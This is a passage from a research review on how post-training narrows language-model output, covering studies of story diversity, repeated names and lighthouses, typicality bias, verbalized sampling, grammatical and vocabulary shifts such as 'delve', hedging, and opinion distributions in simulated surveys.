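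Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested how well unusual wording matches expert judgments of creativity. Twenty-six professional writers gave 8,618 ratings of individual expressions in 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 passages by two OLMo models. An expression counted as creative if a writer thought it made sense by itself, fitted its context and was novel. The researchers then calculated how improbable each expression was, given the word sequences in the models' training data.

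Writers were more likely to call an expression creative if its wording was unusual. An increase of one standard deviation in the measure of unusual wording roughly doubled the odds. But they rarely called expressions creative, so even among the most unusual quarter, only about 9% of the ratings were "creative". About a quarter of the creative expressions had wording less unusual than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which describes a failing relationship in plain words.

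For the OLMo models, expressions with more unusual wording were also less likely to fit their context. Human writing showed no such relation. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 described someone praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which was highly unusual but did not work in context. Saakyan and colleagues did not compare base and tuned models, but their results mean that neither the fall in the Creativity Index nor the rise in OLMo's unseen share can be read as a change in the number of new ideas.

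### Searching for the same meaning

A paraphrase of an old idea can consist entirely of unseen sequences, so a test of novel content has to search by meaning. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, did this for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They split the full pretraining data into chunks and computed an embedding for each. The embeddings and search index took up about 20 terabytes. For each output, they retrieved the 100 most similar chunks, compared these with the output in more detail, and divided the highest similarity by the median similarity for a set of reference texts, mostly written by people. A score of 1 means the output is about as close to the pretraining data as a typical reference text, and a lower score means it is more novel.

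Among answers that passed a correctness check, those from the tuned SmolLM2 models were more novel than those from their base models on arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions, and rewriting. For the older SmolLM family, the effect was clear only on the questions about misconceptions. Some of the comparisons use few answers. SmolLM2 360M gave 40 correct answers to the arithmetic problems before tuning and 117 after, so some of the tuned model's answers are to problems that the base model did not solve.

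The check for correctness also let through doubtful answers. Davydov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about what happens if you swallow gum. The base model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, meaning its answer was far closer to the pretraining data than the reference answer was. The tuned model warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored 0.51. The reference answer is that the gum passes through, so the tuned answer is more novel partly because it departs from the accepted one.

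The search also covered only the pretraining data, so if a tuned model repeats something from its instruction data, the method counts the answer as novel unless the pretraining data contain something similar. Padmakumar and colleagues avoided this problem by including the post-training data in their search, but they searched only for exact wording. A search by meaning through both kinds of training data would show whether the tuned models had combined ideas in new ways or had only learned from the post-training data.

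## Stories written by base and tuned models

Stories on the same topic can differ in pace, mood and voice, and a single similarity score for the whole text cannot show which of these differences tuning reduces. Several studies from 2026 measured such features separately, and others investigated why tuned models' stories resemble each other.

### Continuing a human story

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four 32-billion-parameter Olmo checkpoints finish human-written stories. The checkpoints were the base model and the Instruct model after each of three training stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me A Story (a collection written in workshops from set prompts) and 100 from StoryStar (a website where anyone can publish). The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Each checkpoint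 wrote five continuations from each cut at temperature 1.2, and the author's own ending was the human comparison.

For topic shifts, Li and colleagues computed an embedding of every sentence and the distance $d_t$ between each sentence and the one before it. Their score is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean:

$$CV=\frac{\mathrm{sd}(d_2,\dots,d_T)}{\mathrm{mean}(d_2,\dots,d_T)}.$$

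Distances that alternate between 0.9 and 1.3 have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the score is 0.18. If they alternate between 1.0 and 1.2, the score is 0.09. A story that stays on one subject and then jumps to another scores higher than one that moves in even steps.

A classifier gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels. Li and colleagues added the share of sentences that express surprise or curiosity to the share that express conflict, such as anger or disgust. They chose these emotions because theories of narrative treat them as the source of tension.

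For style, they used an embedding model trained to ignore content. They averaged the sentence vectors within each continuation and measured how much these averages varied across continuations, scaled so that the variation among human endings equals 1. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

| Source | Unevenness of topic shifts | Surprise or conflict | Neutral sentences | Spread of style |
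|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.105 | 41.0% | 28.7% | 1.00 |
| Base | 0.096 | 79.2% | 13.2% | 6.03 |
| SFT | 0.089 | 36.6% | 35.0% | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.081 | 22.0% | 43.1% | 0.49 |
| RLVR | 0.081 | 20.7% | 45.1% | 0.52 |

The topic-shift score was 8.0% below the human mean for the base model, 15.1% below after SFT and 22.2% below after DPO, and it stayed there after RLVR. The final model's average distance between neighbouring sentences was slightly larger than in the human stories (1.167 against 1.133), but the distances varied less. In one story, friends are drinking in a pub. The human author jumps from that night to election day without a transition, while the final model stays with the friends as they plan a street dance.

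To check that the score reflects sentence order, Li and colleagues shuffled each continuation 200 times. The human endings scored 0.023 higher than their shuffled versions, while the final model's continuations scored only 0.005 higher than theirs. Most of the gap between people and the final model therefore comes from how people order their sentences rather than which sentences they write.

The evidence that the base model is also flatter than people is weaker. On Tell Me A Story, the base model and people both scored 0.098, and on StoryStar the base model scored slightly higher (0.113 against 0.110). Even on *The New Yorker*, the shortfall comes mainly from the later cuts. After seeing 40% of a story, the base model scored 0.106 and people scored 0.107, but after 90% the scores were 0.075 and 0.100. The base model's *New Yorker* continuations averaged only about 12 sentences, while the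 human endings averaged 56, and a standard deviation computed from only a few distances tends to be too low. Li and colleagues found that length explained almost none of the variation in the score overall, but it could still affect the scores of the shortest texts. At the 90% cut, all three tuned checkpoints scored about 0.078, slightly above the base model, so the score does not decline from base to final model there.

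### Emotion and style

The base model's stories had a larger share of surprise and conflict than human stories in all three collections. In each collection, the share was closest to the human level after SFT and clearly below it after DPO. On Tell Me A Story, it was 26.5% for people, 44.9% for the base model, 24.3% after SFT and 19.5% for the final model. The classifier put only about 66% of test sentences in the right group of emotions, but if it makes the same errors on human and model text, the measured gaps should be smaller than the real ones.

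Li and colleagues rejected the idea that post-training works like a good editor, cutting excess emotion and making the style consistent. One reason they give is that the final model ends up further from people than the base model was. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, where the base model is 15.5 points below people and the final model 16.4 points above. For surprise and conflict combined, the final model is closer to people, at 20 points too low compared with 38 points too high for the base model. Tuning did not reduce every emotion, since sadness and loss rose from 2.0% of sentences to 10.9%, compared with 8.6% in the human endings.

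The spread of style is an across-input measure, since it compares continuations of different stories. It provides stronger evidence than the summarisation experiments of 2023 that post-training can pull a model towards one style whatever the input. The spread fell from 84% of the human level at the SFT checkpoint to 49% at the DPO checkpoint, with the same prompts. Li and colleagues also compared the five continuations of each opening. The variance in style among these continuations fell to 83% of the base model's after SFT and 37% after DPO, then rose slightly to 43%.

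The final model also wrote in much the same way whichever collection the story came from. The share of surprise and conflict differed between *The New Yorker* and StoryStar by 17.8 percentage points in the human stories and by 3.3 in the final model's. Differences in style between the collections almost disappeared in the model's stories. The tuned models were prompted to keep the same tone, style and narrative voice, so this similarity is partly a failure of steerability.

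The common style was closer to ordinary stories than to literary ones. Li and colleagues compared each model's sentences with the human ones using a statistic that is zero when the two sets have the same distribution of styles. On *The New Yorker*, this distance grew from 0.25 for the base model to 0.52 for the final model, but on the workshop stories in Tell Me A Story it shrank from 0.088 to 0.018. From the workshop stories alone, tuning would seem to have made the model's style more human.

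### How much the prompt contributes

The base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned models received the opening in their chat template with an instruction to continue it. To separate the effects of the instruction from those of the training, Li and colleagues ran the base model again with the same instruction before the opening as plain text.

On matched *New Yorker* stories, the instruction raised the base model's topic-shift score from 0.093 to 0.100, almost the human level of 0.101. The score fell to 0.086 after SFT and to 0.079 in the final model. The instruction therefore cannot explain the tuned models' more even topic shifts.

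The instruction had a much larger effect on style. On *The New Yorker*, it cut the base model's spread from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level, compared with 0.52 for the SFT model. The prompt therefore accounted for more than nine tenths of the apparent narrowing between base and SFT. The base model's spread of 3.02 probably includes text that was not a normal continuation, since its *New Yorker* output averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for people. On the other two collections, the instruction hardly changed the spread.

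This control did not add the chat template itself, and Peeperkorn and colleagues found that the template alone makes stories less varied. The comparisons between SFT, DPO and RLVR do not have this problem. They are evidence that models lose stylistic variety at DPO, whereas the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models lost most of their variety in meaning on WritingPrompts at SFT.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In all nine combinations of model and collection, topic shifts became more even and surprise and conflict became less frequent, though some changes were small. The spread of style fell in only five, and for Llama on Tell Me A Story it rose from 0.75 to 1.35. The single style that Olmo developed is therefore not a general result of post-training.

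### Larger models, narrower stories

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models, which know more, also tell a wider range of stories. They used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion, and paired each base model with the tuned version its developer released. Every story began with "Once upon a time", and another language model gave each one single-word labels for eight features, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the imagery. The diversity score is the entropy of these labels, averaged over the eight features.

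Story variety increased with size in base models but decreased in tuned models, so the gap between them widened. NoveltyBench, an earlier benchmark of varied answers, had also reported that larger tuned models are less diverse when given an ordinary prompt. Springer and colleagues also asked the tuned models to brainstorm ideas before writing, or to write several different stories in one conversation. Both methods increased variety, the second more than the first, but neither made the tuned models as varied as the base models. Variety still declined with size, except when Llama models wrote several stories in one conversation, where it stayed roughly constant.

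Some of the base models' variety may come from bad stories, since off-topic text can receive unusual labels. Springer and colleagues describe many base outputs as low in quality or off topic. But larger base models usually write more coherently, so incoherence probably doesn't explain why their variety increases with size.

Springer and colleagues propose that larger tuned models are less varied because they fit the post-training data more closely. If those data contain a narrow range of stories, a model that fits them more closely will write a narrower range. In their own training runs, models that assigned higher probability to held-out post-training data wrote less varied text, and so did models trained on more examples. These runs are better evidence than the comparison of released models, because a developer may use different post-training data for small and large versions.

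West and Potts's games also suggest that the result depends on the post-training. Meta's Llama Instruct models became more predictable with size, while the Tülu models built on the same base models became less predictable. The games tested random moves rather than stories, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the decline with size always occurs.

Springer and colleagues then tried to keep the variety by separating what a text is about from how the model writes it:

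$$P(y|x)=\sum_z R(z|x)\,Q(y|x,z).$$

Here $z$ is a short description of the content, such as a topic, an action and the people involved. $R$ is the probability of choosing that content for prompt $x$, and $Q$ is the probability of writing text $y$ once the content is fixed. The researchers put such descriptions in front of the pretraining documents, so the base model learned to generate a description and then a matching text. During SFT, they trained the model to predict only the answer, not the description. On stories, their 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap in variety to its base model. The method requires descriptions in the pretraining data, so a developer cannot simply apply it to an existing assistant.

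*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examined the emotional arcs of stories and the types of opening they used. Both became less varied even after post-training with methods meant to preserve diversity. The preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the reward. A method can therefore preserve variety in word sequences or embedding distances while the stories still become more alike in their openings and emotional arcs.

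### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found repetition that a reader can see without statistics. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think model five short prompts, such as "Write a story", and ran each prompt a thousand times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1%, and the name Elias in 26.5%.

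Names varied by model. Elias appeared mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. Elias occurred about 10,750 times per million words in Gemini's stories, compared with nine in Claude's. Lighthouses were common in the stories of all four models.

Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's public training data for the origin of these words. The name Elias occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of contemporary novels, 4.0 times in the fiction in Olmo's pretraining data, 52.7 times in the stories used for post-training, and 2,428 times in the generated stories. The post-training data are therefore the most likely source, but the name is far more common in the generated stories than in those data.

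At least one of the eleven words appeared in 3.0% of the training stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno therefore emphasise preference data, although about two thirds of all the stories containing these words are in the SFT data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) goes further and calls their result an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno's study does not establish this, because it tested no base model, did not compare checkpoints, and did not retrain a model without the stories containing these words.

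The DPO figure also counts only preferred answers. If lighthouses appear equally often in the rejected answers, DPO would do little to make them more common in the model's stories. A simple next step would be to count them in the rejected answers too.

Frequency across all training stories may also be the wrong comparison. Many people name the characters they want when they ask an assistant for fiction, and Hamilton and Mimno found a great deal of fan fiction in the data. If only a few prompts leave the subject open, and the answers to those often feature Elias or a lighthouse, the model could learn from a small number of examples to answer open requests the same way. Hamilton and Mimno suggest instead that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves harmless stories about lighthouses, but they did not test this explanation.

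### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a more general explanation of why preference tuning narrows a model's output. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If the raters who judge pairs of answers share this tendency, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, the reward will favour ordinary answers even when unusual ones are just as good. They write the reward as

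$$r(x,y)=r_{true}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{ref}(y|x)+\epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{true}$ is the real quality of answer $y$, $\pi_{ref}$ is the base model's probability for it, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is a term that depends only on the prompt.

Under the RLHF objective with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The bias contributes a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{ref}}$, which equals $\pi_{ref}^{\,\alpha/\beta}$, so

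$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{ref}(y|x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{true}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as sampling whole answers at temperature $1/\gamma$. Suppose two equally good stories have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7 and the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06. This applies especially to fiction, where a prompt can have many different, equally good answers.

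The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that raters tended to judge the more probable answer more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 using those from the GLM 4.5 base model.

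This is better evidence that the bias exists than of how strong it is. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The estimate also uses log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average per token, the exponent for a 500-token story falls from 6.7 to about 1.01. Tuning would still favor more predictable stories, but by far less than the formula predicts.

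Another difficulty is that much of the loss can come before preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the embedding diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 checkpoints and found 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The drop between the base model and SFT was about 70% of the total, although the change of prompt may account for some of it. Human taste could have influenced the SFT examples too, but the derivation does not cover that possibility. In Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, human raters do not choose between the answers, so their taste cannot directly explain narrowing from those pairs.

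The lighthouse stories do not fit the theory easily either. Sharpening a base model's distribution should favour outputs that were already likely, yet Elara is almost absent from Olmo's pretraining fiction. The name could still have been likely for the base model after the words "Write a story", or SFT could have made it likely before DPO sharpened the distribution further. Testing the base and SFT checkpoints on Hamilton and Mimno's prompts would distinguish these possibilities.

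### Asking for several stories with probabilities

Based on this theory, Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompt called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five stories, each with an estimated probability, instead of one. They argue that the most likely reply to a request for one story is the most typical story, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution is a range of stories like those in the pretraining data.

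For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting produced three versions in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves one side of the bed cold. The new prompt produced an email from a departing friend, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses during a set.

The prompt raised embedding diversity to 1.6–2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting across poems, stories and jokes. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones from the same developers. Thirty people per task rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

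| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes but hardly helped for stories, where the gain came mainly from requesting probabilities. The story improvement was a modest 0.32 points, and the test covered only ten topics. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), which used questions with many short answers, requesting probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, requesting many answers.

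On the Tülu 3 poems, the prompt gave the DPO model about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% under ordinary prompting, so it recovered a little over half of what the model had lost. Zhang and colleagues did not report this comparison with a base model for stories. The two models' diversity also differs in kind, because a base model draws each poem independently, while a tuned model that writes five in one reply has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them, as the tuned models in the random-number tests did within a sequence.

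*Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that without a target of 400 words, the prompt produced single sentences instead of full stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), human annotators judged which of two stories had a narrative closer to that of a third. Model stories were more alike than human ones across model families and sizes. Two other simple remedies, raising the temperature and telling the model what to avoid, did little to change this.

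Verbalized sampling needs no access to a model's weights, so it also works with commercial assistants, unlike the method of Peeperkorn and colleagues, which mixes in the base model's predictions.

### One good story or ten different ones

Greater variety matters little if the stories are worse. GPT-4.1 mini nearly always preferred the stories of the finished Olmo 3 models to the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues found that the RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, wrote stories about as varied as the base model's but won only about half of their comparisons. Their training did not reward creative writing, so the result does not show that a model can keep its variety while learning to write better.

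A model's preferences may not match a reader's. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that model judges favour text they can easily predict and agree poorly with professional writers about creative work. In its own experiments, post-training made a model's writing more predictable but hardly changed its preferences as a judge. A base model used as a judge might therefore favour predictable stories too. The crowdworkers' preference for tuned poems on three of four topics is better evidence of human taste, but only for four-line poems. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they noticed or minded the more even pacing.

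Comparing stories two at a time also hides repetition. Someone who sees a polished story about a lighthouse keeper and a rambling one by a base model will sensibly choose the polished one, but might choose differently after reading nine more stories about lighthouse keepers. Preference data usually come from such separate comparisons, so a model gets no credit for telling the next reader a different story. To measure the value of variety, researchers would have to show people sets of stories from each model and ask which set they would rather read.

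## Vocabulary, grammar and hedging

A reader soon notices when a tuned model puts a lighthouse keeper in every story, but its grammatical habits show up only when someone counts them. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues (2025) counted 66 features of English, from past-tense verbs to contractions, in text by people, base models and tuned models. The list of features comes from the linguist Douglas Biber, who used it to describe how kinds of writing differ.

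The researchers collected 12,000 human texts: academic articles, news, out-of-copyright fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They took about 1,000 words from each and split the excerpt in half. Each model received the first half and generated the next 500 words, which the researchers compared with the human second half. The models were Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, each in its base and Instruct versions, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which have no public base models. The base models received only the text, while the tuned models also received an instruction to continue in the same style, tone and diction.

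The analysis kept the 8,290 texts that every model had continued with at least 100 words. Some models refused to continue violent or sexually explicit texts (Reinhart, 2025, *Human-AI Parallel Corpus*). The remaining sample is therefore less violent and explicit than the original, which probably hides some differences in vocabulary.

### Grammar before and after tuning

The table shows the human rate of each feature per 1,000 words, and each model's rate as a percentage of the human rate. A present participial clause is one like "checking her watch" in "Checking her watch, Ana left". Nominalisations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". Phrasal coordination joins two words of the same kind, as in "pots and pans". An agentless passive, such as "the window was broken", leaves out who did something.

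| Feature | Human rate | 8B base | 8B tuned | 70B base | 70B tuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 94% | 224% | 102% | 261% | 527% |
| Nominalisations | 14.6 | 88% | 145% | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Phrasal coordination | 6.1 | 92% | 187% | 97% | 170% | 194% |
| "Because" | 1.5 | 121% | 38% | 105% | 38% | 20% |
| Adjectives before a noun | 43.8 | 79% | 100% | 83% | 104% | 150% |
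| Agentless passives | 7.8 | 101% | 96% | 98% | 89% | 53% |

The largest percentage differences are in rare features. The tuned 70B model writes about 2.7 more participial clauses per 1,000 words than its base model. Its use of nominalisations rises by a smaller percentage, but that amounts to nearly nine more per 1,000 words.

Reinhart and colleagues conclude that tuning pushes models towards a dense, noun-heavy style and makes their text less like human writing. Of the 57 features that best distinguished the sources, the 70B base model is closer to the human rate in 35, but the tuned model is closer in 19. For example, tuning brought the use of adjectives and first-person pronouns closer to the human level.

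These averages show that the typical style has shifted, but they don't measure variety. A model could double its use of participial clauses and still vary as much from text to text as people do. The evidence that tuned models converge on one style comes from studies that measured variation, such as the comparison of Olmo's story continuations.

### How well a classifier separates the sources

Reinhart and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify which of the seven sources a text came from, using the text's feature rates. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors were between the two sizes of the same model. It misclassified 4.2% of the models' texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as a model's.

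A simpler classifier, which adds up weighted feature scores, was trained to distinguish each model's text from human text. Its accuracy was about 95% or more for the GPT models and 92% for the tuned Llama models, but only about 75% for the base models. This fits the claim that base models write more like people. However, random forests trained on the same pairs typically reached 93% to 98%. They can use combinations of features, so base text must differ from human text in how features occur together, even where the average rates match. Repetition may be one reason, as in a document by the 8B base model that repeats the name Deborah 308 times.

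The classifiers carried over poorly to other material. On abstracts that GPT-3.5 wrote for scientific preprints, those trained on tuned models did better than chance, while those trained on the base models scored at chance (50%).

### House styles

GPT-4o shares only some of its habits with the tuned Llama models. Both GPT models use about half as many agentless passives as people do, while the tuned Llama models use them at close to the human rate. The GPT models seldom begin a clause with "and", but every Llama model does so more often than people do.

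Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compared 16 models from several developers, again by asking them to continue human texts. They combined Biber's features into six dimensions, each made of features that tend to occur together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns both contribute to a narrative dimension. On each dimension, they divided the average gap between the model's text and the author's own continuation by the standard error of the change between the two parts of the human text. This accounts for changes in the authors' own style, which are larger on some dimensions than others.

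A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so these scores can look very large. With 400 texts, a gap of 50 standard errors is only 2.5 times the standard deviation across texts.

Most models shifted English text from an involved, conversational style towards an informational one, consistent with the dense style that Reinhart and colleagues found. They also replaced references that depend on the situation with explicit ones, but generally kept the text as narrative as the original. Some models came very close to the human style overall, depending on the prompt and temperature, so a strong house style is not inevitable.

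The benchmark's only matched pair is the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B. It also includes davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, which Milička and colleagues chose because newer base models may have trained on text written by other language models. If so, comparing a recent base model with its tuned version will understate how far assistants have moved from a model trained on human text alone. Comparing davinci-002 with a recent assistant avoids that problem, but the two also differ in age, size and pretraining. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) has the same limitation because it compares older base models with newer tuned ones.

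The use of em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of AI writing, varies widely by developer. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked models for essays on ten everyday topics and counted the em dashes. The Llama 3.1 8B base model used 0.49 per 1,000 words and its tuned version used none. Over ten essays, they differ by four or five dashes at most, far too few to establish an effect of tuning. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 and DeepSeek V3 used 6.95. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12.

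Freeburg attributes the differences between developers to RLHF, but the test did not include the other developers' base models, so their pretraining could be responsible instead. Whatever their cause, the differences mean that Llama's punctuation is not a reliable guide to that of other assistants.

### Whether human feedback taught models to "delve"

Tuned models also overuse particular words. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used "tapestry", "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as humans did. The best-known example is "delve", which became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT appeared.

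In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether human feedback causes models to overuse certain words. They had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, each from its halfway point. Both versions received the same prompt, which removes a confound present in most comparisons of this kind. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had. Of 32 words that earlier studies had identified as typical of AI writing, 28 were also more common in the tuned model's text.

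The individual increases are less reliable. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. But in a base corpus of 2.3 million words, 0.6 per million is one or two uses, so one more or fewer would have changed the percentage greatly. "Radar" and "theanine" were also in the top 20. Juzek and Ward traced "radar" to a few abstracts about radar, where the tuned model had stayed closer to the subject than the base model.

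The comparison cannot show which stage of training caused the model to overuse these words. Juzek and Ward attribute the overuse to preference tuning because SFT is not known to cause it. But SFT is a plausible source, since a model trained on example answers written by another model can pick up that model's vocabulary. Counting the same words after each stage of Olmo 3's training would test this directly, and Juzek and Ward mention the Olmo family as a good option for later work.

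In their second experiment, Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer text with such words. The tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored each version by adding up its words' percentage increases in frequency from the base to the tuned model, then chose 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths but very different scores. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and excluded nearly half for failing attention checks or answering too fast or too little. In the remaining 4,039 choices, people picked the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

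A preference that small could still matter, because with a KL weight of 0.05, the optimal RLHF model would multiply the odds of the preferred version by almost seven.

The preference is less certain than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made as many as 20 of them and the same 30 pairs recurred. They also report a highly significant result from a regression that allows for this, but that result compares the average with 0, when chance is 0.5. The published figures imply a standard error of $0.524/33.2\approx0.016$, so the average of 0.524 is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance, below the usual threshold for significance.

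The results for "nuanced" were the opposite. It had the largest increase, yet when the version with more of the listed words contained it, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers now recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, but more data would be needed to confirm this.

The experiment did not test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained any of 21 notorious words. Their earlier paper from Florida State University, *Why Does ChatGPT 'Delve' So Much?*, reports that a tuned Llama model assigned higher probability to abstracts full of such words than its base model did. But participants in that study reacted much more negatively to "delve" than to the other words. This could also reflect a backlash that came after the first assistants were trained, since the raters who shaped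 them had not yet read thousands of texts containing the word. Post-training clearly made these words more common in Llama's text, but the evidence that raters' taste was the reason is weak.

### Hedges and boosters

The same counting works for hedges and their opposites, boosters, which strengthen a claim ("this really helps"). Several of Biber's categories roughly match hedges and boosters, so Reinhart and colleagues' corpus provides direct counts for matched pairs. The table converts their percentages into uses per 1,000 words.

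| Category | Human | 8B base | 8B tuned | 70B base | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can", "may", "might", "could" | 5.7 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| "Seem", "appear" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Downtoners ("barely", "slightly") | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Emphatics ("really", "for sure") | 9.2 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Amplifiers ("absolutely", "extremely") | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

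After tuning, the first three categories together rise by a little under one use per 1,000 words, and the two kinds of booster together rise by about one. Tuned Llama therefore uses slightly more of both, with no clear move towards caution or confidence. Biber's list also has a category called hedges, for phrases such as "something like", but it was among the features that helped the classifier least.

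These counts are a crude measure of commitment because possibility modals don't always express doubt, as in "She could see the harbour." The models were also continuing novels, podcasts and news stories, where they seldom had to answer a question in their own voice. No comparable count seems to exist for base and tuned models' answers to questions.

Comparisons between tuned models and people give conflicting hints about the effects of tuning. Jiang and Hyland, cited by Reinhart and colleagues, found fewer markers of certainty and doubt in ChatGPT's essays than in students'. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) examined 75 essays from four recent assistants and found about twice the human density of what it calls performed hesitancy, such as announcing that an issue is complex without saying what is uncertain. The prompt told the assistants to take a clear position, acknowledge a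 counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, so some of the hesitancy may result from these instructions. Neither study included base models, so neither can show what tuning changed.

Tuning may affect hedging differently depending on the subject of the question. It would reduce hedging on factual questions if raters reward answers that sound sure, and increase it on questions about contested values if they also penalise answers that take sides. An average over both kinds of question could hide both effects. For example, if hedges fell from 10 to 6 per 1,000 words on factual questions and rose from 10 to 14 on questions about contested values, an even mixture would show no change.

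Even counting hedges separately for moral questions would miss some evasions. "Philosophers disagree about whether eating meat is wrong" contains no hedge, but it doesn't commit the writer to a position on eating meat. Tuned models often give neutral answers to political questions, and these can be worded just as firmly.

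## The spread of opinions in simulated surveys

Surveys with fixed options give a model less opportunity to reply neutrally, and people's answers to them are already on record. Comparing the two sets of answers can show, for example, that a model never chooses an option that 30% of people choose. Measures of text similarity could not identify which opinions had disappeared from Olmo 3's answers to the PRISM conversations.

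Researchers also want to use language models as substitute respondents, for example to test a questionnaire before paying for a real survey. A model is useful for this only if it reproduces people's disagreements and not just their most common answer. This ability is separate from which opinions the model expresses when it isn't simulating a respondent.

### Polls with lettered options

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a test of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They gave each question, with lettered answers, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to one and treated the result as the model's distribution of opinion.

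They compared it with the human distribution using the Wasserstein distance $W$. This is the least amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other, with each amount multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. With $N$ ordered options, $W$ is at most $N-1$, so the match on each question is

$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}.$$

The base models generally matched people's opinions better than the tuned models did. On similarity to political moderates, for example, the OpenAI base models ada and davinci scored 0.82 and 0.79, text-davinci-002 scored 0.76, and text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, scored 0.71. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. On contentious topics, it seemed to give the most common answers of liberals and moderates without reflecting the disagreement within those groups.

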